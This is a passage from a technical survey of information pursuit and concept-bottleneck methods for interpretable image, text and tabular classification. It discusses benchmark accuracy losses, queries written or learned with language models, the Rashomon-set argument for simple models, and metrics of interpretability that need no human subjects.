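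The link to IP depends on an artificial set of random variables. Let Z be a vector whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The "answer" to the query for concept vector d is the dot product of d and Z, and the quantity to predict is the dot product of x and Z. The concept vectors must be known exactly. Under these assumptions, every answer and the target are jointly normal, and the information in one answer depends only on c, the cosine of the angle between d and x:

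I = −½ log₂(1 − c²)

A cosine of 0.3 gives 0.07 bits of information and a cosine of 0.6 gives 0.32 bits, so the most informative concept is the one whose cosine with the image has the largest absolute value. For later choices, the same formula applies to the parts of d and x that the concepts already chosen cannot reproduce. Each time the unexplained part of x halves in length, the uncertainty about the target falls by 1 bit.

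The resulting rule differs from ordinary matching pursuit only in dividing by the length of the unexplained part of each concept vector. In simulations with random vectors, both methods recovered hidden combinations equally well. An earlier theorem shows that, for a given set of vectors, one method recovers every combination of certain concepts if and only if the other does.

On one graphics processor, choosing 10 concepts for every ImageNet training photograph took about 6 hours, and choosing 50 took about 40 hours. A linear classifier then predicts the category from the weights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared this method with variational IP on five image collections, giving both the same concepts. For a given number of concepts, this method was more accurate than variational IP on three collections, about as accurate on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), and less accurate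 on the bird photographs.

Part of this advantage comes from a change in the task. Ordinary IP selects each question using only the earlier answers, whereas the sparse-coding version compares every concept with the complete image vector before it picks the first one. This makes its early concepts more predictive, but the method cannot work when answers arrive one at a time, as in a conversation with a patient.

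The algorithm also now looks for concepts that help reconstruct the image vector, whether or not they help distinguish the labels. For a photograph of a tiger, it chose "black and white striped fur" and "prey animal" with positive weights and "salty flavor" and "witch" with negative ones. It also gave a positive weight to "a Savannah", although the picture showed no savannah, presumably because CLIP associates tigers with that habitat. For an aircraft carrier, it gave a large weight to "originated in Sussex, England", which the classifier then almost ignored. These concepts are readable, but a person who saw only the photograph would not have given them as answers.

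Inaccurate concept vectors cause errors, so to reduce them Liang and colleagues let training adjust each vector within a fixed distance of its starting point. Their method was more accurate than the original sparse-coding version on four of the five collections, all but the birds, and took about a tenth of the time. Allowing a larger distance can increase accuracy, but the vector labelled "striped fur" may then represent something else.

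*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) also selects concepts from the complete image, but picks them all in one step. It reports about 83% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 32 concepts, compared with roughly 60% for variational IP after seven questions. The figures are hard to compare because variational IP saw only seven patches of pixels, while Neural Concept Verifier used phrases scored by CLIP.

### Keeping the concepts consistent

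Matching pursuit treats concepts as an unordered list, so it can choose both "animal" and "vehicle" for a picture of a cat. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal prevented this by arranging the concepts in a tree (*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, 2026). For ImageNet, they used WordNet, a database of English words that groups categories under broader ones, up to 14 levels deep.

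Their dictionary contains the differences between each category's vector and that of its parent. The vector for "cat" is then a sum along one path:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

The algorithm starts at the top of the tree and, at each step, considers only the children of the category it has reached. A wrong choice near the top would make the choices below it wrong too, so the algorithm keeps several partial paths and drops those that reconstruct the image worst. Keeping 32 paths instead of 1 made the choice of concepts more accurate and added little running time.

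Nguyen and colleagues measured precision, the share of chosen concepts that lie on the correct path, and recall, the share of concepts on that path that the algorithm chose. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and a ten-category subset of ImageNet, their method had higher precision and recall than ordinary matching pursuit and CBMs, with similar classification accuracy. It also classified ImageNet images more accurately than the other interpretable methods when there were only a few training images per category.

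These scores show that the explanations agree with the tree, but not that they identify what is visible in the picture. Each path ends in the predicted category, whose vector is the average CLIP vector of its training images. The final step for a cat therefore shows that the image resembles the average cat more than it resembles mammals in general. The difference between "polar bear" and "bear" may well represent white fur, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but nothing in the method requires it to. The results also depend on the tree. CIFAR-100 has no suitable tree, so Nguyen and colleagues built one with a language model, and they warn that such trees can contain inconsistencies.

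### When the probabilities come from a language model

A language model can play Twenty Questions without special training, since it can both write questions and guess the answer. To apply IP, a program can read the probability the model gives each candidate label. These probabilities are often miscalibrated, meaning that labels given a 90% probability are not right 90% of the time. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* shows the effect in a game about animals, where the entropy calculated from the model's probabilities stayed roughly flat as the answers came in, so it was little use for ranking questions.

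Conformal IP replaces entropy with the size of a prediction set, which contains every label whose probability exceeds a threshold τ. To choose τ, the developer runs the model on calibration examples with known labels and records the probability it assigns to each correct label. For a target of 90%, the developer chooses τ low enough that the set includes the correct label in about 90% of those examples. An overconfident model sometimes assigns the correct label a tiny probability, which lowers τ and makes the sets larger. The size of the set therefore reflects how often the model has been wrong, as well as how confident it appears.

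An inequality from information theory connects the two measures. If C is the prediction set and 1 − α the target, then approximately

H(Y | X) ≤ λ + (1 − α) log₂ E[size of C]

where λ depends on α and the number of labels but not on the query. At each step, conformal IP picks the query expected to leave the shortest list on average. This minimises an upper limit on the entropy, which need not select the same query as minimising the entropy itself. With 20 possible animals and α = 0.1, λ is about 1 bit, so the limit stays at 1 bit even when every list has shrunk to one animal.

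Ideally, each history would have its own threshold, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Instead, the method uses one threshold for each chain length, so the 90% target applies to the average over random histories and may not be met for a particular history.

*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* tested the method with one language model thinking of one of 20 common animals and another trying to identify it within 20 questions. Both were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The answers were either "yes" or "no" or free text, meaning full sentences. The experiment also included Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that looks several questions ahead and adds up the information gains along each possible path. It works only with yes-or-no answers. The results are averages over five runs:

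| Method | Answers | Average questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP | yes or no | 11.40 | 31% |
| Conformal IP | yes or no | 11.87 | 37% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | yes or no | 13.57 | 57% |
| IP | free text | 10.04 | 65% |
| Conformal IP | free text | 10.58 | 83% |

With free-text answers, conformal IP was 18 percentage points more accurate than IP and used about half a question more. Its accuracy also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 18 for IP. With yes-or-no answers, the gain was 6 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 11 and could easily be due to chance.

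The yes-or-no results are poor for such an easy game. Five perfect questions are enough to identify one of 20 animals, and the greedy rule with error-free attributes needed only 5.73 questions to identify one of 50. Here IP asked 11 questions and was usually wrong. The greedy rule is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. The model's probabilities and the use of only four random samples for each entropy estimate are more plausible causes.

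Free text helps partly because a sentence can contain more than one bit and may reveal things the question did not ask about. If the reply to "Does it live in water?" is "No, it lives on the African savannah", most of the information comes from the second half. A person can still read the exchange, but the question no longer shows what the guess was based on.

The choice of question also mattered less with free-text answers. In a version of the game where the questions came from a fixed list of 85 attributes, conformal IP beat random selection for the first six questions, and then the two were about equally accurate. With yes-or-no answers, both forms of IP were clearly better than random selection.

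Uncertainty of Thoughts beat both IP methods on yes-or-no answers by at least 20 points, although it asked roughly two more questions on average. Looking ahead may explain the advantage, but it might not help as much on other tasks. *Project Hermes* (2026), which describes a system for checking health predictions from wearable devices, compared greedy selection with planning three questions ahead on synthetic data. The greedy rule obtained 94% of the information in 1 to 2 seconds, while planning took more than 30 seconds. In a system that talks to a person, only a large improvement in accuracy would justify that delay.

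### Matching the method to the task

Generative IP is most useful when training data are scarce, because its assumptions about how answers depend on one another can partly make up for missing examples if those assumptions are roughly right. Chattopadhyay and colleagues predicted this in 2023, and results on two symptom-checking datasets with about 500 training patients each gave some support. A generative method was slightly more accurate on both than variational IP. Generative IP also requires a more manageable amount of computation when the query set is small and has few possible answers.

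With more data or a larger query set, variational IP is usually the better choice, because choosing a question takes one pass through a network and adding queries hardly slows it down. Training gets harder, though, because the number of possible histories doubles with every query added. For images with thousands of candidate concepts, the sparse-coding version avoids that training, but it needs a model like CLIP that represents images and phrases in the same space. It also needs the whole input at the start, so it would not suit a doctor deciding which blood test to order next.

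Of the four, only Conformal IP is designed for questions not listed in advance, but it still needs labelled examples to set its thresholds. In one medical test with only 36 calibration cases, its prediction sets contained the correct answer less often than intended.

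## Benchmark experiments on the loss of accuracy

A predictor that receives only the answers to readable questions can lose accuracy in two ways. The query set may omit something relevant to the label, or the chain may stop before collecting everything the query set could supply. In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues scored four predictors on the same five tasks, so each loss can be measured separately. The first was the best black box they knew of with access to the raw input. The second was a neural network that received the answers to every query. The third was IP's own probability model, also given every answer, and the fourth was IP as normally run, which stops early.

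| Accuracy (%) | Black box, raw input | Network, all answers | IP's model, all answers | IP, stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.83 | 99.15 | 99.05 | 96.78 |
| KMNIST characters | 98.83 | 95.10 | 94.25 | 91.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 96.70 | 88.43 | 87.56 | 85.60 |
| Bird species | 82.70 | 76.30 | 76.80 | 76.73 |
| News headlines | 86.45 | 71.48 | 71.72 | 71.21 |

Using the query set lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on MNIST, 3.7 on KMNIST, 8.3 on Fashion-MNIST, 6.4 on birds and 15.0 on headlines, measured as the gap between the black box and the network with all the answers. Stopping early lowers it by another 2.3, 3.2, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.5 points, respectively. IP's probability model accounts for the rest of the loss, which is less than a point on every task.

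Stopping early causes most of the loss only on MNIST. On KMNIST the two losses are about equal, and on the other three tasks nearly all the loss comes from the query set. A developer can recover the stopping loss by allowing longer chains, but no stopping rule can recover the loss from the query set. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the stopping point for each task where the curve of accuracy against chain length began to flatten, and on the image tasks the chains used only about 2% of the available patches.

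### What the query sets leave out

For clothing, the patches together cover the whole image, so a predictor given every answer has information about every pixel. But each answer shows its pixels only in black or white, which makes a patch easy to read as an edge or a piece of background. Without shades of grey, shirts and pullovers look much alike. The 8.3-point loss in accuracy comes from simplifying the answers and has little to do with the use of questions.

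Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the loss on headlines to word order, which the queries ignore. This is probably only part of the cause. The queries cover 1,000 word stems, of which an average headline contains 8.6, so they also miss many of the words. In addition, the black box was BERT Large, a language model pretrained on a huge amount of other text, while the network given the answers to all the queries had a single hidden layer and no pretraining. Testing a network that received every word in scrambled order would help to separate these causes, but the researchers did not do so.

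The image tasks have a milder version of the same problem. The black-box scores are the best in the literature, whereas the network given all the answers had only four layers. Some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from the query set may come from using a weaker network.

The clothing results also show that IP can be badly overconfident. It needed 14.5 patches on average to reach 99% confidence in a label, but its model was only 87.6% accurate even when given every answer.

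### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

On birds, IP scored 0.4 points higher than the "network with all the answers", a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 5,800 test photographs. The comparison is also loose, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues took the 76.3% from the sequential CBM of Koh and colleagues, which used 112 attributes instead of 312 and fed their raw scores into a weighted sum.

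The 6.4 points lost on birds come from mistakes the network makes when answering the questions from photographs. Error-free answers are enough to identify the species, so the loss is not due to gaps in the experts' vocabulary, at least as the data define it.

But the annotations in this collection of photographs, called CUB, match the species so closely only because they were set by majority vote within each species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew and Pastor, 2026) compared these majority-vote labels with the original annotations of individual photographs and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Classifiers trained on the individual annotations identified the species about 37% of the time, roughly half as often as a typical concept model that predicts the same attributes from the pixels.

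A concept model can identify species more accurately than its concepts allow only if its concept scores carry other information about the species. Saralajew and Pastor identify four design choices that let the scores carry such information: how much of the photograph each score can draw on, whether the concepts share features, whether a score depends on the length of the feature vector, and whether the model is also trained on the species label. The first mattered most. When they restricted the network to small local patches of the photograph, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Also training on the species label raised that accuracy again but made the concept predictions less accurate.

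These results suggest that the gap to the black box's 82.7% accuracy might grow from 6.4 points to nearer 40 if the answers had to rest on local evidence for each attribute. The 40-point figure is pessimistic, because the individual annotations contain many errors and a network that sees only small patches will struggle with legitimate attributes such as the bird's overall shape. The accuracy lost by using the attribute vocabulary is probably between 6 and 40 points, and the current benchmark cannot narrow that range much.

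### Questions written by a language model

Experts had spent years describing birds, but nobody had a comparable list of attributes for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. In *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to write one. They prompted it for the useful visual attributes of each category, with values. For the blue jay, GPT-3 returned entries such as "Size: Medium", which a program turned into the query "medium size". CLIP answered each query by scoring how well the phrase matched each picture, so no person had to label anything.

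GPT-3 produced 518 queries for birds, which Chan and colleagues compared with the experts' 312 attributes, using CLIP to answer both. The two sets performed about equally for the first 16 queries, but after 96 the GPT-3 set was ahead by roughly 7 percentage points. In the examples they examined, the expert set led to questions mainly about colour, while the GPT-3 set added bill shapes and patterns such as "mottled". The lead doesn't prove that GPT-3 is a better source of knowledge about birds than the experts, because its set was larger and CLIP may respond better to phrases written by a language model.

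The answers turned out to matter more than the questions. With GPT-3's queries and CLIP's answers, variational IP reached 63.6% on birds, 13 points below the 2022 system, which used the experts' attributes and a network trained to recognise them. The comparison with label-free CBM, a concept bottleneck model that also takes its concepts from GPT-3, was mixed:

| Accuracy (%) | Variational IP | Label-free CBM |
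|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 categories) | 94.1 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| Bird species | 63.6 | 74.3 |

Chan and colleagues attribute the two worse results to CLIP, whose similarity scores are too noisy for fine details. Longer chains of queries improved accuracy on some datasets. After 100 queries on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet, Variational IP matched the accuracy of a network that had the answers to all the queries, but it never did so on the bird dataset or CIFAR-100.

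Their method also omits the filters that label-free CBM uses to remove poor concepts. They argue that IP will not select such concepts anyway, because they provide little information. This is convincing for concepts that never appear in the data and for duplicates, which add nothing once IP has selected one of them. It is less convincing for queries that name a category. With 200 equally likely species, "Is it a blue jay?" provides only 0.045 bits, so IP will not begin with it. But once the blue jay is one of two equally likely candidates, the same query provides a full bit, and IP may well select it, which would make the explanation circular.

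### Learning the questions from data

In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) used training data to search about 300,000 phrases written by language models for the few hundred that would work best as queries for a given task. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they turned the selection into a problem they could approach with gradient training.

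Each of the K places in the query set holds a vector that training can move freely in CLIP's space. Before the system uses the vector, it replaces it with the nearest vector that belongs to a phrase in the pool. The queries stay readable because the classifier only works with real phrases. However, the replacement also blocks ordinary training, since a small movement usually leaves the nearest phrase unchanged. The training procedure therefore computes the gradient as if the replacement had not happened. The query changes once the vector moves closer to another phrase. In one run, "driver" became "driver on the road" and finally "van on the road".

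The querier refers to queries by their place in the list, so if the phrase in place 17 changes from "wide mouth" to something else, what the querier has learned about place 17 becomes misleading. Kolek and colleagues therefore alternated between four training steps for the querier and classifier, with the queries frozen, and one step for the queries, with both networks frozen. On CIFAR-10, this gave 95.1% accuracy after 10 queries, compared with 87.0% when the queries and both networks were trained together. Alternating raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the bird dataset and made almost no difference on CIFAR-100.

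The learned sets beat sets written by a language model on all six image collections in the study. With yes-or-no answers, the method reached 74.5% on birds after 100 queries and 75.2% on CIFAR-100 after 50. In a separate comparison with four CBMs, it scored 68.0% on CIFAR-100, and the best CBM scored 67.9%.

That last result is weak evidence about short chains. To match the CBMs, Kolek and colleagues used an older CLIP network and soft answers, and allowed 823 queries. The concept set that Liang and colleagues used for CIFAR-100 also works out to 823 concepts, so the model probably used its entire query set. The lead of 0.1 points on 10,000 test images could easily be due to chance.

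Kolek and colleagues maintain that accuracy improves with no loss of interpretability, because every query is still a phrase in plain language. Their own example shows why a reader might disagree. For a photograph of a jellyfish, the chain included "spaghetti-like strands" (yes), "lizard" (no), "anemone" (yes) and "UFO" (yes). The first phrase is a fair description of the tentacles, but a jellyfish is not an anemone and only resembles a UFO. "Anemone" is also nearly the name of a rival category, the sea anemone, and label-free CBM's filters are designed to remove such queries.

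### The cost of yes-or-no answers

Kolek and colleagues insist on hard answers because a similarity score can carry more than the presence or absence of the thing named. They also measured what this costs, by running the same method with soft answers, and separately with query vectors that did not have to match a phrase:

| Accuracy (%) | Queries asked | Full method | Soft answers | Vectors without phrases |
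|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 | 10 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.1 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 84.0 | 87.7 | 84.9 |
| Bird species | 100 | 74.5 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 100 | 82.4 | 87.2 | 82.1 |

Hard answers lower accuracy by about 7 points on CIFAR-100 and bird classification, and by less than 2 on the easy ten-category tasks. Restricting the queries to real phrases usually lowers accuracy less, and does not lower it at all on car classification.

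A hundred yes-or-no answers could in principle distinguish far more than 200 species, so the number of bits does not explain the loss. One possible cause is the way the system turns similarity scores into answers. For each photograph, it rescales the scores so that the least similar phrase in the query set gets 0 and the most similar gets 1, then counts everything above 0.5 as "yes". The answer to one question therefore depends on which other questions are in the set, and adding a phrase that fits the photograph extremely well can change another answer from "yes" to "no". Using labelled examples to set a separate threshold for each question might recover some of the 7 points.

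Some of the information in a soft answer may be information a reader would not want the model to use. A score of 0.83 for "yellow belly" might reflect how yellow the belly is, which is legitimate evidence, or it might reflect a general resemblance to flycatchers. Accuracy figures cannot distinguish these cases. They show that soft-answer and hard-answer results are not comparable, although papers often put them in the same table.

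Liang and colleagues, whose method lets the concept vectors move, limited that movement to a distance of 0.1. On ImageNet, the average concept moved 0.097, so nearly all of them must have moved about as far as the limit allowed. This suggests that, with a higher limit, training would have moved them further from their original meaning to gain accuracy. On the scene dataset Places365, the average was only 0.041.

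### Whether the gap has closed

Recent concept-based classifiers score much higher. Cagliyan (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, collected results from 2023 to 2026. The best score on birds rose from 66.8% for the leading 2023 method to 86.7% for CBM-Suite, a 2026 method, which exceeds the 82.7% of the black box in the 2022 comparison. CBM-Suite also reached 92.5% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the best score rose from 72.1% to 83.7% for HybridCBM, a 2025 method.

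Most of this progress may come from stronger underlying networks, or backbones, rather than from concepts. The older methods in Cagliyan's comparison use convolutional networks, while the two leaders use vision transformers, which are newer and generally stronger. The choice of backbone can affect accuracy more than anything else. Label-free CBM scores 58.6% on birds in Cagliyan's table and 74.3% in that of Chan and colleagues. Liang and colleagues note that the higher-scoring version uses a backbone trained specifically on birds, which probably explains most of the 16-point difference. To measure how much a concept layer reduces accuracy, one has to compare it with a black box on the same backbone.

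Some methods also narrow the accuracy gap by adding unnamed units, known as a side channel, that pass information beyond the concepts to the final classifier. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that the prediction then no longer depends only on things a person can understand. That paper instead trains the final classifier to imitate a black-box model. This can help the classifier use the concept scores better, but it cannot restore information that the scores lack.

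The most careful comparison on a shared backbone is the one that Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) made in *ANYBOTTLE*. Their method starts from a frozen network and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activity down into thousands of recurring patterns. A black box trained on the same frozen network serves as a teacher. The method finds the images on which the concept model departs most from the teacher, looks for patterns in the regions that the teacher relies on and the concept model overlooks, and adds the pattern that best explains the difference. It repeats this until the two models are about equally accurate or further patterns stop helping. The table shows how many concepts it selected, and how far the result was above or below the teacher in percentage points:

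| Task | Concepts, soft | Gap, soft | Concepts, hard | Gap, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 everyday categories) | 34 | +0.3 | 90 | +0.1 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 89 | +0.3 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 141 | −0.9 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 79 | −1.2 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 335 | +0.7 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 465 | −4.6 |

On average, the concept model is 0.4 points behind the black box with soft values and 0.9 points behind with hard ones. Two text tasks gave similar results with soft values. The concept model scored 90.4% on sorting news articles by topic, 0.2 points below its teacher, and 76.0% on labelling sentences from medical abstracts, within 0.1 points of its teacher. The concept model can also stop early, as a query chain does, by taking concepts in a fixed order until its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts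 for a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% confidence for a polar bear.

By this measure the gap has nearly closed, but the comparison favors the concept model in two ways. The teacher is a small two-layer network on a frozen backbone, so a black box trained end to end might do better. A concept model can also come close to a weak teacher and still be inaccurate. On the medical abstracts, with a different language model as teacher, the concept model beat the teacher by 16 points but reached only 44%.

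The concepts are patterns that the network had already formed, rather than questions that someone chose to ask, and an automated system names them after the selection is finished. One concept, named "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", also responds to what are probably chainsaw handles. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is at least practical with a few dozen concepts. Such a model is interpretable by design in how it gets from concepts to predictions, but the meaning of each concept depends on a post hoc explanation.

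A model still loses a lot of accuracy when it has to put its evidence into words before it answers. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, tested this with three vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. The model looks at a picture and writes up to five statements relevant to a question, such as "pancake, has on top, butter". It then answers from the statements alone. The comparison is exact because the same model also answers directly from the picture.

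| Accuracy (%) | Direct | From statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions about photographs (GQA) | 60.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | 78.3 | 68.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, GQA | 61.4 | 48.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, TextVQA | 78.3 | 69.4 |
| Gemma3-12B, GQA | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemma3-12B, TextVQA | 76.1 | 60.4 |

Across six benchmarks and three models, answering from statements lowered accuracy in 16 of 18 cases. The exceptions were Gemma3 on two sets of college-level problems. On GQA, larger versions of the models did not reliably lose less accuracy. InternVL3.5's loss fell from 14 points to 9 between its smallest and largest versions, but Gemma3's rose from 6 to 13. These are small models by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one might write more useful statements. The method for combining the statements may also contribute to the loss. On a sample of 100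 questions, Qwen3-VL scored 59% when it read all its statements together, compared with 53% for the standard method, but with so small a sample the difference could be due to chance.

The loss of accuracy therefore depends on where the concepts come from. Predictors that use concepts a program extracts from a network can match a modest black box built on the same network. Predictors that use questions or statements in ordinary language still lose several points of accuracy on most tasks, and often more than ten. High accuracy also does not show that the concepts are meaningful, since random concepts can score just as well.

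### Tables of data

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the common assumption that a more readable model must be less accurate. She argues that when data come as a table of meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous arrests, complex models often perform no better than simple ones. In those cases, using a black box gives up transparency without improving accuracy.

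The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is secret. Angelino and colleagues built an alternative in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2018), using records from Broward County, Florida. Their program searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

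where λ sets how much accuracy an extra rule must add to earn its place. The program builds lists one rule at a time and discards any beginning that provably cannot lead to a better list than the best one so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no list made from the candidate rules does better on the training data. One of its results predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
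- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences

and otherwise predicts no arrest. This list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid reached a similar conclusion in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in their data, and a simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

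The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems. The company behind the tool replied that its risk score uses only a handful of the 137 items on its questionnaire. If so, COMPAS is a fairly simple but secret model, and beating it shows only that secrecy is unnecessary. The rule lists of Angelino and colleagues also performed about as well as random forests and boosted trees, which is more relevant because those models combine large numbers of decision trees and are clearly complex.

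### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect simple models to do well. For most datasets, many different models are almost equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Formally, the Rashomon set contains every model f in a class F whose error L(f) is within a small margin θ of the lowest possible:

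{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr made this argument precise in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). Suppose the Rashomon set is a share r of all the models in F, and N simple models are scattered through F as if at random. The chance that the set contains at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − r)^N. With 10,000 simple models and a share of one in a thousand, a good simple model almost certainly exists. With the same number of simple models and a share of one in a billion, the chance is about one in 100,000.

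It is usually impossible to calculate r for a realistic class of models. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign: r tends to be large when very different algorithms reach similar accuracy on the same data. Later work by the same group links large Rashomon sets to noise. This fits the reoffending example, where chance plays such a large part that no method gets much more than about two-thirds of predictions right. A few crude rules capture most of what is predictable, so a complex model can add little.

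### Why images and text may differ

Each column of a table is already a readable query. The black box and the rule list receive the same answers, so the query set causes no loss of accuracy, and the only issue is whether a simple function of those answers is accurate enough. A photograph consists of pixels, which mean nothing individually. Someone has to turn them into answers first, and the 2022 results show that most of the accuracy on clothing, birds and headlines is lost at that stage.

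The Rashomon argument cannot help with a loss of this kind. If word queries cannot support much more than 71.5% accuracy on headlines, no model that uses them comes within 10 points of an 86.5% black box, so the share of good models among them is zero. The argument also concludes that a simple model exists, but a simple model is not always readable. A small network that works on raw pixels is simpler than a large one, but nobody can follow how it reaches its predictions either.

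The accuracy lost by using a simple model also depends on how noisy the data are. A photograph of a digit almost always shows clearly which digit it is, and black boxes reach 99.8% accuracy. With so little noise, small improvements in a model keep raising its accuracy, and crude rules do worse by comparison. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained ordinary decision trees on the same answers that IP used. The trees scored 90.2% on MNIST, 68.8% on birds and 63.0% on headlines, between 7 and 9 points below the predictors that had every answer. Since the inputs were identical, this gap reflects the trees' simplicity, although trees are usually grown greedily, and a search like that of Angelino and colleagues might find a better one.

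Rudin replies that accurate interpretable models could exist for images as well, if researchers looked for forms of explanation suited to images. The main example is the prototype network, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. Its accuracy is within a few points of a black box with the same backbone. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that such a network learns its prototypes from data, so nothing guarantees that they match the features a user cares about. The user sees two similar patches and has to guess whether the network matched them by colour, texture or outline.

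Two results in the image experiments support Rudin's view. A weighted sum, about as simple as a classifier can be, achieved the 76.3% on birds and did as well as IP with its deep probability model. Stammer and colleagues found that a simple classifier on a few dozen or a few hundred extracted patterns nearly matched a neural network that used the backbone's full output. Once good features exist, the step from features to label seldom needs to be opaque. The difficulty is getting features that are both informative and correctly named. Tabular datasets avoid this difficulty only because people did that work when they chose the columns.

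## Measures of interpretability that need no human subjects

Two predictors can be equally accurate even if one bases its label on five answers and the other on fifty. To compare them, researchers need to measure interpretability as well as accuracy. Testing whether people understand the chains of questions and answers takes time and money, so papers often report quantities that a program can calculate, such as chain length or the improvement in accuracy after a correction.

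### Chain length and its units

The simplest measure is the average number of queries. In 2022 experiments by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the number of patches needed to reach 99% confidence averaged 5.2 on MNIST digits, 12.9 on KMNIST characters and 14.5 on Fashion-MNIST clothing. They took the increase as a sign that harder tasks need longer explanations. That is plausible, but the stopping rule probably accounts for some of the increase. On KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they required the confidence to stay at 99% for five queries in a row, which adds queries regardless of how hard the task is.

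The chains for news headlines average 199 queries because a headline contains so few of the listed words that almost every answer is "no". In one run the program made 60 queries before it found a word that was in the headline, "trailer", and the probabilities had hardly changed until then.

A chain of 199 answers is still an explanation in the formal sense, because it contains everything the classifier received. But few people would read it, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed only the 20 queries that had changed the posterior most. This shorter list is a readable post hoc summary of a model that is interpretable by design, but it no longer determines the prediction, because the label also depends on the omitted answers. For example, if 100 absent words each lower the odds of "Food & Drink" by 1%, together they lower them by 63%.

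Chain length also depends on how much one query may ask. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran IP on MNIST with four patch sizes:

| Patch size (pixels) | Queries | Pixels seen | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 2.7% |
| 2 × 2 | 9.6 | 32.8 | 4.2% |
| 3 × 3 | 5.2 | 44.7 | 5.7% |
| 4 × 4 | 4.6 | 54.7 | 6.9% |

The largest patches give the shortest chains but use the most pixels. A reader may not want either extreme, since a single pixel means little and a large patch can contain several features. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose 3 × 3 patches because they judged, without measuring it, that a patch of that size usually shows a single edge or stroke. In the extreme case, a single query could return the whole image, and the chain would have length one and explain nothing. Chain length is therefore a fair way to compare strategies that use the same query set, but a poor way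 to compare query sets.

### Accuracy at every length

The average length also depends on the confidence threshold. The area under the accuracy curve, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used to compare variational IP with its rivals, avoids the need to pick one. If A(k) is the accuracy at k queries and |Q| is the size of the query set, the normalised area is

(1/|Q|) ∫ A(k) dk, taken from k = 0 to k = |Q|

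This is the average height of the curve.

A small invented case shows what can go wrong. Two predictors share a set of 10 questions, and their accuracy changes in a straight line between the points where the slope changes:

| | 0 questions | 2 questions | 4 questions | 10 questions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 10% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Predictor B | 10% | 47.5% | 85% | 95% | 0.73 |

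The areas are equal, but A is better for anyone who wants a two-question explanation, and B for anyone who can read ten answers. If the developer adds 10 useless questions that both predictors leave until the end, the curves continue flat to 20 questions and the areas rise to 0.765 for A and 0.84 for B, though neither predictor has improved. Areas are therefore not comparable across query sets, even after normalisation.

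Two curves can also differ in how the questions are distributed across inputs. On some tasks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues let the chain stop early on easy inputs, so an average of ten questions can combine shorter and longer chains. On the CIFAR photographs, they asked the same number of questions about every image, so an average of ten means ten for each image.

### Correcting the concepts

Interventions test more directly than length or area whether an answer affects the prediction in the way its name suggests. In the usual experiment on a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a program called an oracle stands in for the expert and corrects more and more concepts, using the true values from the annotations. If the score named "bone spur" represents bone spurs, correcting it should raise accuracy.

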